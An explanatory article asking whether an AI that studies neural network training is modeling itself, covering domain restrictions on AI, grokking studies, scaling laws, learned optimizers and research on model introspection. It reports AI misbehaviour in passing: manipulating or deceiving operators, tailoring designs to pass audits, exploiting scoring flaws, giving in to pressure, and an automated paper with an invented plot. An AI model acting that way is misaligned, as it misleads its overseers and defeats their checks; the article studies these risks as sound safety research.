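# Whether an AI That Studies Neural Network Training Is Modeling Itself

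## Restrictions on self-modeling and the study of neural network training

A domain restriction is a safety measure that limits the subjects an AI system may learn or reason about. Some proposals would keep a powerful system from modeling human minds, and in some versions its own mind, while letting it work on science and engineering. Proponents hope that a system without a detailed model of people or itself would be less able to manipulate its operators or redesign itself, but could still solve problems like protein folding.

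A restriction on self-modeling is hard to apply to deep learning science, which uses experiments and theory to study how neural networks train and what they learn, often with small networks on artificial tasks. The system doing the research would probably be a neural network too, even though the field seems about as impersonal as fluid dynamics. Whether the research is a study of itself depends on what counts as a self-model, which here means a model of a system that the same system holds and treats as being about itself. No developer has put a frontier system under such a restriction, so experiments on ordinary language models provide only indirect evidence about a restricted one.

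### Networks, weights and training runs

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with an input. The network's architecture is the number of layers, their width, and the operations that link them. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models share one architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The transformer is distinguished by "attention", a mechanism that picks out the most relevant parts of the input.

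Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and the optimizer is the rule that changes the weights so as to lower it. The simplest optimizer computes

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

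In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues divide any deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, so nothing about the process is hidden, and they see its complexity as the obstacle to a theory. None of the four ingredients refers to a person, though the data may well come from people.

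### A small study of weight decay

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 5 hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares networks that learn it to the fruit flies of neuroscience, since both are small enough to analyze completely and still informative about larger systems.

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) used addition on a clock with 97 hours, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. Verma trained a small transformer with about 820,000 weights on half of the sums and tested it on the other half. The runs differed mainly in weight decay, an extra term in the optimizer that shrinks every weight at every step. At Verma's learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 shrinks each weight by a thousandth per step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient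 of the loss keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

Networks on this task tend to memorize first. They get every training sum right and do badly on the rest, and then, sometimes very much later, accuracy on the test sums jumps to nearly 100%. Researchers call the delayed jump "grokking". Verma found that weight decay controls whether and when it happens:

| Weight decay | What the small transformer did |
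|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Almost always stayed at memorization |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | Generalized in roughly 90 to 100% of runs, with the wait falling from 1,090 epochs to 83 |
| 10 | Collapsed, with every attention unit computing the same pattern |

The threshold estimate of 0.0158 comes from 210 runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. Other architectures had different thresholds, about 0.051 for a plain network without attention, 0.037 for an LSTM (an older design that reads its input in sequence), and 0.014 for Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. A transformer with 85 million weights collapsed at a weight decay of 1.0, although the small one did well at that value. Verma therefore limits the claims to small models on modular arithmetic and makes none about language models.

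Other studies have found roughly the same pattern. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports long memorization on the 97-hour clock with no weight decay, a rapid jump with a decay of 1, and no marked memorization stage with a decay of 2. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on a different toy task, detecting whether the first three digits of a string contain an odd number of ones. Those networks also stayed stuck with too little decay and learned nothing with too much. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers a grid of 1,890 runs on a 23-hour clock with a simpler optimizer. In the runs that generalized, the learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps to 80% test accuracy had a median of 0.92. Decay alone would shrink a weight to about 40% of its size in that time, so the wait for the jump seems to be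 roughly the time decay needs to shrink the weights substantially.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairly clear account of that work by reverse-engineering one such network. The network learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30% of the sums, and its test accuracy jumped after around 10,000 epochs. To add *a* and *b*, the trained network places each number on a circle by computing the sine and cosine of the angles 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113, for five values of *k*. It then combines these using the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, and scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is largest when *c* is correct. This mechanism develops gradually, starting well before test accuracy improves. The jump comes at the end, when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

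General knowledge of networks consists of findings like these about how architecture, optimizer, data and scale shape what any network learns. The pattern around the threshold seems to hold for a much larger class of networks, though the exact value is specific to one small transformer.

### The behaviorist genie

The proposal closest to a ban on self-modeling is the "behaviorist genie", described on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Arbital uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. A behaviorist genie does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which declined to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

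Arbital lists four hazards that the restriction might reduce. One is "mindcrime", in which the system mistreats a model of a person so detailed that the model might itself be a person. Another is deception and manipulation of the programmers, which is easier with a good model of how they think. A third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The last is the modeling of distant hostile superintelligences, because an AI that works out in detail what such a being would want could end up acting under its influence.

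A system's knowledge of itself matters mainly for recursive self-improvement, and Arbital's proposal is tentative even on this point. According to its summary, the genie does not model human minds "or possibly its own mind", and the corresponding design goal is only to make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". Because the ban on self-modeling is a means of limiting self-improvement, research could comply with the ban and still make self-improvement easier, or violate it harmlessly.

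Arbital describes several drawbacks of these restrictions. Barring a system from studying cognitive science, its programmers and itself would rule out several obvious ways to learn what people value and to make progress on alignment generally. Most of the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction would remain. Other kinds of genie might be easier to build, and there may be no set of permitted models that is both useful and safe. Enforcing the restrictions, whether through lists of approved topics or human monitoring, would require constant vigilance.

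Excluding a subject from an AI's models is also hard to define. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Because most facts connect to many others, a naive ban would probably lead the AI to build something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. If the excluded subject is the AI's own workings, general knowledge of neural networks is an obvious candidate for that substitute.

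In a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control until it starts to think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. The second objection seems strong for models of humans but applies less clearly to self-models. There, the worry is that the system will become more capable, and a system that behaves well at one level of ability may not at the next.

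Much of the case for restrictions of this kind concerns only models of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge more work on AI that doesn't model human preferences and behavior. Their main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and the design looks good to the engineers who check it. If the AI doesn't know what looks good to engineers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good, but if it does know, it may have tailored the design to the check. They add that bugs are more dangerous in a system that understands people, and they share Arbital's concerns about manipulation and mindcrime. None of this is an argument against self-models. A system could know all its own weights without knowing what impresses an engineer, and the argument about audits would not apply to it.

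### STEM AI and alignment work

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes how to apply the idea to current machine learning. A "STEM AI" model trains purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers use transparency tools to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. It might still build other models that do, which is a separate problem. The main benefit, which Kumar and Garrabrant also had in mind, is that a system without complex models of human behavior is much less able to trick anyone. Hubinger thinks the economic returns could still be enormous, and mentions protein folding and nanotechnology.

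The drawback is that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that "can't be used to do alignment work". Its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all, which rules out thinking about how to align AI systems with them. Hubinger worries that such a system would produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without helping to make that AI safe. The only proposed remedy is to use STEM AI to develop technology that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation.

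Deep learning science looks like an exception. Hubinger divides alignment into an outer part, whether the training objective is one people would want a system to pursue, and an inner part, whether training actually produces a system that pursues it. The outer part is hard to approach without knowing something about people. The inner part is largely a question about training, because many different networks fit the same data, and something about the architecture, the optimizer and the data determines which one training produces. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats that question as alignment research. It proposes studying which choices of optimizer or architecture tilt a network toward helpful or deceptive behavior. It also proposes mapping the conditions under which training runs end in different solutions, for example when some models memorize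 and others generalize. Verma's study is such a map for a tiny case, and a system could produce it without knowing anything about humans.

Deciding what counts as deceptive still requires a model of people, but the human researchers can supply it. They can pose a question about arithmetic and work out for themselves what the answer implies for a chatbot. The more serious doubt is whether answers from toy tasks hold for large models. Pearce and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to apply such techniques to the largest models. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, because the same phenomena recur in very different networks.

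The exception is hard to apply to research on neural network training. Unlike an AI that studies protein folding, an AI that studies how transformers train may be an example of what it studies, a transformer produced by a training run with its own optimizer and perhaps its own weight decay setting. If Verma's results hold only for 820,000-weight models that do addition, they are of little use for alignment and reveal nothing about the AI doing the research. The more widely they hold for transformers, the more useful they are and the more they also apply to that AI.

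AI systems already do research of this kind. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), language models receive code that trains transformers on modular arithmetic, then propose experiments, run them and write them up. One of the resulting papers gave different layers different learning rates to speed up generalization. The quality was uneven, and one write-up included an invented plot. Its successor, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, produced 51 ideas and 25 papers for about $250. These were ordinary language models, which had learned about AI from human text before they ran any experiments. They show that a network can do this research, but not what a network that had never read about AI companies, chatbots or itself would make of the same results.

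The first question is whether the research breaks the ban. Arbital's restriction covers "AI minds" as well as human ones, but a network that adds numbers on a clock face is hardly a mind, and the system studying it may never connect it with itself. The second question is whether the research makes the system able to improve AI systems like itself, whether or not it makes that connection. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning partly for safety and partly because it should give faster training and better performance from the same computing power, and it is hard to see how a system could learn what helps with safety without also learning what improves performance. The third question is whether anyone can draw a workable line between studying networks and studying oneself. Verma's transformers range from 820,000 to 85 million weights, and somebody would have to decide how large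 a network the restricted system may study and whether it may ever run the experiment on a network of its own design.

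## When a model of neural networks is a model of oneself

Whether research on neural networks breaks a ban on self-modeling depends on what counts as a model. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that an object is a model of something, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about that thing. A street map is a good model of a city for a driver but a poor one for a plumber. Minsky called the relation "inherently ternary" and thought that definitions that leave out the observer end up circular or ambiguous.

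For an AI system that does deep learning science, the observer could be a developer or the system itself. Verma's results on weight decay are a model of a chatbot for its developers to the extent that they help the developers predict how it trains, even if the chatbot has never seen the results. For a self-model, the system has to be both the observer and the thing observed, but Minsky's definition doesn't require it to know that, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease from an unlabeled blood sample without knowing that the blood is their own.

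The definition also makes modeling a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the question. A large research system might learn something from Verma's study about how weight decay affects its own training, but nothing about what weight decay value to use.

### Four conditions

"Modeling itself" can mean at least four things:

1. Coverage: the model applies to systems like this one.
2. Specification: the model includes this system's own architecture, size and data.
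3. Self-identification: the system takes the model to be about itself.
4. Use: the model affects what the system goes on to do, or how its own weights change.

Strictly speaking, a self-model requires self-identification. But a developer who wanted to ban self-modeling could mean any of the four, and a system can meet some of them without the others.

### A calculation with the Chinchilla scaling law

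A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformer language models, from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (mostly weights), and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

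Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text.

The team also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values N^0.34 is about 4,868 and D^0.28 is about 2,517, so

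L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric mean over the text.

This fit has since been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. Their version gives a loss of about 1.97 for the same network. They traced the discrepancy to rounded exponents and to a curve-fitting program that had stopped too early. The two losses are close, but the 2022 numbers imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla had. The old coefficients still appear in surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Newer formulas, like the one in *Skaling* (2026), mostly extrapolate better, and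 *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula does worse the further it extrapolates.

Suppose the system doing this arithmetic is itself a transformer with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It gets 1.94, the same result a pocket calculator would give, because the formula depends on the parameter count N and the token count D, not on who is calculating.

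Coverage holds for the transformer but not for the pocket calculator. Specification also holds for the transformer, at least for size and amount of data, but this could be an accident if a researcher happened to ask about a network of that size. Self-identification holds only if the transformer also believes that it has 70 billion parameters and connects that belief to the calculation. Nobody has used the result for anything yet. To tell whether the system was modeling itself, an auditor would need to know not only the arithmetic but also what the system believes about itself and what it does next.

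Two numbers also specify very little about a network. The formula gives the same loss for every transformer with that N and D, whatever the width of its layers. Even N depends on how one counts parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists a network from the original study with a reported size of 44 million parameters, for which the standard parameter-counting formula gives 42 million.

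### Four systems

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating weights. It takes in the gradients and running statistics of earlier gradients, and outputs the change to each weight. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one for 4.5 GPU hours on four image tasks, with images only 8 pixels wide. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks it was trained on. It was competitive with AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), a version trained with a different method beat a well-tuned AdamW on every task.

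By Minsky's definition, a learned optimizer is a model of neural networks, but only for the narrow question of which change to the weights will lower the loss. The optimizer is also a neural network, so the model plausibly covers the optimizer itself. But in these experiments, it changes only the weights of other networks.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed that separation. They took ten learned optimizers with random weights and had randomly chosen members of the group train the others. About every three hours, they compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one. Progress was poor at first because none of the optimizers could optimize, but as they improved, they also became better at training each other. Within the ten-day run, they overtook Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on the training tasks,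 even with Adam's learning rate tuned separately for each task. *VeLO* (2022) later described an attempt to train a new version of a learned optimizer with the old one. The resulting optimizers tended to become unstable, and the paper called self-improving optimizers "currently out of reach".

In the experiment by Metz and colleagues, coverage holds and specification more or less holds, because the optimizers processed gradients for networks with the same design as their own. Use clearly holds, since each round of training changed the optimizers that would carry out the next. Self-identification is missing, because an optimizer in the group processed another optimizer's gradients just as it processed those of an image classifier. It could not represent that a network was like itself, let alone that the network was itself.

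The program that fitted the Chinchilla law meets none of the conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues used a general-purpose algorithm from 1980 to adjust five numbers until the formula matched the training runs, and they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points. The algorithm is not a neural network, so a law about transformers doesn't cover it. The program stopped early, which turned out to be the most consequential fact about it, and the law it produced doesn't describe that behavior. The team's research influenced what happened next only through people, who chose to train a model a quarter the size of its predecessor, Gopher.

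If a language model wrote and ran the same program, it would get the same five numbers, but coverage would now hold. A ban based on coverage would therefore permit or forbid the same result depending on what kind of machine produced it. Any ban on self-modeling has this feature, because a fact about transformers is a fact about oneself only if one is a transformer.

A language model that explains why transformers memorize before they generalize is also describing itself, if the explanation is true of transformers its size. The question contains no specification, and the answer usually doesn't affect the model afterwards. It is hard to tell from the reply whether the model has learned that it is a transformer. It may have learned this and still write "transformers" throughout, or it may write "models like me" only because AI assistants in its training text do. A chatbot's answers are therefore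 weak evidence about a system that had learned only science, which might have learned as much about transformers without learning that it was one.

A language model with its own training logs has a much fuller specification, which includes the loss at every step, the learning rate, the mix of data, and perhaps even the weights. Minsky saw no paradox in a system that contains a complete description of itself. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can print out its entire description and still carry out any other computation, including working out what it would do in a hypothetical situation. No machine can analyze each of its steps as it takes them, because it would never get past the first. But Minsky saw no logical obstacle to a machine understanding its basic principles of operation or, with enough memory, fully examining a recorded state. For a neural network, deep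 learning science would supply the principles and the logs would supply part of the record.

Whether the model takes the logs to be about itself may depend on the label. A capable model will probably believe a file labeled "your training run", but it may treat one labeled "run 17" like any other run, notice that the learning rate was too high at the start, and suggest a lower one. The suggestion would be just as useful to the developers under either label. It is harder to say whether the model could work out from an unlabeled file that the run was its own, since that depends on whether self-identification can follow from coverage and specification.

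| System | Coverage | Specification | Self-identification | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers that train each other | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Program that fits a scaling law | No | No | No | No |
| Language model asked about transformers | Yes | No | Unclear | Usually not |
| Language model with its own training logs | Yes | Yes | Only if it recognizes them | Depends on the task |

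If coverage is enough, an AI that studies neural network training is modeling itself whenever its results apply to networks like it, as some results about clock arithmetic probably do. If a ban requires specification, it permits most deep learning science, because the networks studied are small and built for artificial tasks. The exceptions are logs, and experiments on networks of the system's own design. Under the strict definition, which requires self-identification, the AI is not modeling itself until it connects the results with itself, so the answer could change suddenly with no change in the research. If use is the test, the answer depends on whether the results feed back into the system, as they did for a group of optimizers that had no conception of themselves.

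Banning self-identification looks like the wrong way to limit self-improvement, which is Arbital's purpose, since the learned optimizers improved without self-identification. Banning coverage would be too broad, because it would prohibit everything that applies to neural networks, including many results that don't improve anything.

### Self-models in philosophy and robotics

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about what a "self-model" requires. In *Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2004) defines self-modeling very broadly, as the case where an information-processing system emulates itself. The definition doesn't require the system to recognize the target as itself, so a transformer that analyzed its own logs without knowing they were its own could qualify. Predicting a single loss value probably wouldn't be enough, because Metzinger also describes a self-model as a model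 of the system as a whole.

Metzinger's account of the conscious self is much narrower. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), he argues that a "system-model" becomes a self-model, and a conscious self appears, when the system can no longer recognize the model as a model. People feel that they have a body, rather than experiencing an image of it. Metzinger adds that the human self-model has a permanent causal link to the body through constant signals from the organs of balance, the gut and the blood vessels.

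A language model that read a scaling law and concluded "this is about me" would fail both tests. It would recognize the formula as a formula, and the formula wouldn't change if the developers retrained the model the next day. But these tests are about consciousness, and the worry about self-improvement doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. A system can still plan well with a self-model that it recognizes as a model.

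Metzinger accepts that a self-model can be entirely unconscious, as in a robot that the roboticist Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006. The robot had four legs and eight motorized joints, and it had to discover the shape of its own body. It made a random movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that could explain them. Then it found the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, carried it out, and used the new data to improve the models. After several rounds, it used the most accurate model to plan a way of walking. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and learned to limp.

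The robot meets the conditions of coverage, specification and use, and it worked out the specification for itself. Self-identification is less clear. The robot moved its own legs according to the model, which is one way of treating a model as being about oneself. But its designers had built it to apply the model to that body, and it had no models of other robots to confuse with its own. An AI that studies neural networks could have models of thousands of them and would have to identify one as itself. The robot's success therefore shows that a machine can have a useful self-model, but not that an AI studying neural networks would acquire one.

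Even people can identify with the wrong object. In the rubber-hand illusion, which Metzinger also discusses, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while a probe strokes their real hand, hidden from view, in the same rhythm. The person comes to feel the strokes in the rubber hand and, when asked to point to the hidden hand, points too far toward the rubber one. A language model could make a similar mistake if somebody gave it another model's logs under its own name. It would then identify itself with the wrong specification. That would not strictly be a self-model, since the logs describe a different system, but the language model might plan around them as if they were its own.

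## How much general knowledge of networks reveals about one network

Suppose a system knew everything deep learning science could establish about transformers, but had never seen its own logs, test results or weights. How much it knew about itself would depend on how much transformers differ internally. If they were all nearly alike, the research would describe the system in detail. If they differed a lot, the system would know itself about as well as people know their own bodies from an anatomy textbook, which shows where the heart is but not the reader's blood pressure.

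Anything that general knowledge of networks doesn't reveal about a particular system would have to come from records of that system or from privileged access, which is a way of learning about one's own states that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: people know they are hungry without watching their own behavior. To enforce a ban on self-modeling, developers can withhold records, but a list of forbidden topics would not stop a system from reading its own states, if it can.

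### What networks have in common

A network turns each input into activations, the numbers that its units pass from layer to layer. Unit 500 in one network has no particular relation to unit 500 in another, so researchers usually compare networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines, networks become more alike in this respect as they grow, even if some process images and others text. The proposed reason is that they converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

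The evidence is mixed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarizes that re-examination's objection that there is also more room for chance correlations, so some of the apparent agreement may be spurious. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) still finds agreement between vision and language models after calibrating the scores, and this generally increases with the models' capacity. The agreement is much weaker under stricter measures of distance. For example, two networks might agree that "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "bridge" without agreeing on how much closer.

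*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses a similarity score called CKA to compare language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864, so training made them less alike. The trained models resembled each other mainly in the layers that process the input, before those that produce the answer. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data, rather than to a common model of reality.

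For a system that studies its own class, the reason networks are similar matters mainly because it affects how far findings about one network carry over to another. If shared training data is part of the reason, a system trained only on science might represent things differently from the models in these comparisons, even if it is also a transformer. If networks are similar mostly in how they process input, the research would reveal more about how the system reads a problem than about how it decides on an answer.

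### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks can have the same architecture, training data and settings and still turn out differently, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) tested how much the seed matters by training 45 language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way for nearly all of them, but there were some outliers. A system that had read this study would know how its own training had probably gone, but not whether it was an outlier.

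Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different random seeds. The models start with nearly uniform guesses, quickly become more alike, then quickly diverge, and finally slowly become more alike again. This last phase is faster in larger models and never happens in the smaller ones. The models also agree more on frequent tokens and function words, such as "of" and "the", than on rare tokens and content words. This suggests that general knowledge of networks would be a better guide to a large system than to a small one, and to a system's grammar than to what it talks about.

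The seed also limits how well anyone can forecast a network before training it, even with a perfect scaling law. Its effect on average scores seems to be very small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three 3-billion-parameter training runs that differed only in their seed and averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. A warm-up on artificial strings of brackets raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the three runs differed by up to 1.6 points, and the effect of the warm-up ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Somebody who knew the whole training recipe could have predicted the average gain but not whether the warm-up would help with grammar. However, three seeds at one size are thin evidence, and similar averages can hide larger differences on individual benchmarks.

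*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a language model fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task, with two different random seeds. Both versions got 60% of the answers right, but their predictions overlapped on only 20% of the questions. This is the most extreme example possible, since two models that each get 60% right must agree on at least 20% of the questions. Still, the paper finds substantial variation on individual questions across standard language benchmarks. A system could therefore know its approximate score from research on models that differ from it only in their seed, and have little idea which questions it would get wrong.

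*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain "fingerprints" of their training seed. These would distinguish a system from otherwise identical systems trained from different seeds, but general research could at most describe what such fingerprints look like. The system would need to examine its own weights or outputs to find its own fingerprint.

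### Predicting behavior from other models

Most of these comparisons concern scores and probabilities, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured behavior. They tested nine language models and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one of the nine tests, a user pushed back against a correct answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each academic subject. They then tried to predict each model's pattern across subjects from the average of the other models alone.

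The average correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.83 for the subjects in which a model answers well, and 0.89 for the situations in which it exploits flaws in how a task is scored. On a test of whether models follow policies when they work as agents, it was −0.09. To estimate how much of the pattern belongs to the individual model, Blandfort and Pawar use

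individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 98% of c, the share is about 0.04, which is roughly their estimate for capability. For the policy tests it went up to about 0.97.

So an AI that knew how its peers behave could predict its own strengths quite well, but some of its habits hardly at all. The estimates depend on which models are compared. Blandfort and Pawar's predictions also come from tests of finished AI assistants, and a restricted system would not have this kind of information. If it had studied only small networks doing arithmetic, it would have to use what it knew about weight decay to predict how often a chatbot gives in to pressure, and no established theory connects the two.

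### Predicting oneself

The usual starting point for privileged access is an experiment in *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), who asked language models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to say what the second character of its response would be if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have continued with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning.

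Models that hadn't been fine-tuned did about as badly as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior, drawn from a set of 30,000. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it is generally the stronger model. On types of prompts that neither had seen in this training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, as a separate analysis found that GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

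After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues also changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it was not just reciting memorized facts about itself.

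The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves: the middle layers compute the answer to the hypothetical prompt as they normally would, and later layers extract the answer's second character. This would explain why the models failed when the imagined answer was long, for instance when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write. It would also make the ability rather narrow. The network would predict its behavior by starting to carry it out, much as people can find out whether a joke amuses them by hearing it. Neither method produces a general description of the network or the person. A model with this ability might predict its next word and still be unable to describe its architecture or learning rate.

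Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the two models were. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it could be its own best predictor without any special access. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some differed only in their random seed.

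The researchers measured each model's grammatical preferences by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and by asking it which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical sibling. On 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed, a model's replies matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25, and no better than they matched a sibling's. A second experiment on word prediction, which included nonsense sentences with no correct continuation, had the same result.

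Comparing a model with its siblings is the right way to find out whether its self-knowledge goes beyond knowledge of its class, but it makes the test hard to pass. The siblings' probabilities were so similar that Song and colleagues could not statistically distinguish a model's match with its sibling from its match with itself, so there was little individual knowledge to have. If siblings are that similar in grammar, a restricted system would learn nearly everything about its own grammatical preferences from research on its siblings, without introspection.

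### Later tests of self-prediction

Several later studies also found no advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether language models predict their own mistakes better than those of other models, and found no consistent difference. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama explain Qwen's behavior and vice versa. Success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

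*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines more natural behavior. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. The researchers tested whether models could predict if an edit like this would change a behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on such cases, some about themselves and some about the other model. Each model's behavior was as predictable to the other model as to itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that saw only the transcript, did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves.

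Other results are more favorable to privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers and checked how much the explanations helped other models predict their behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from access to private reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

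Blandfort and Pawar's study is the most useful for separating self-knowledge from knowledge of the class, because they asked the same questions about "you" and about capable AI agents in general:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
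| The model's prediction about itself after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves matched other models (0.25) almost as well as the model that gave them (0.27). Giving a model its own record helped, but an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same record (0.28 against 0.19). The word "you" mostly made the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behavior, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Frontier models were not detectably better at self-report than small ones.

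Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation for much of the disagreement. A network computes its answer to one prompt in a single pass, so fine-tuning can connect that answer to a report about it. But no single pass contains the rate at which the network gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. Karvonen and colleagues' questions would also be difficult to answer by self-simulation, because the model would have to simulate two full responses and compare them. The explanation doesn't fit one of Binder and colleagues' results. When they trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, Llama did slightly worse than GPT-4o (74.5% against 76.5%), even though the answers were short.

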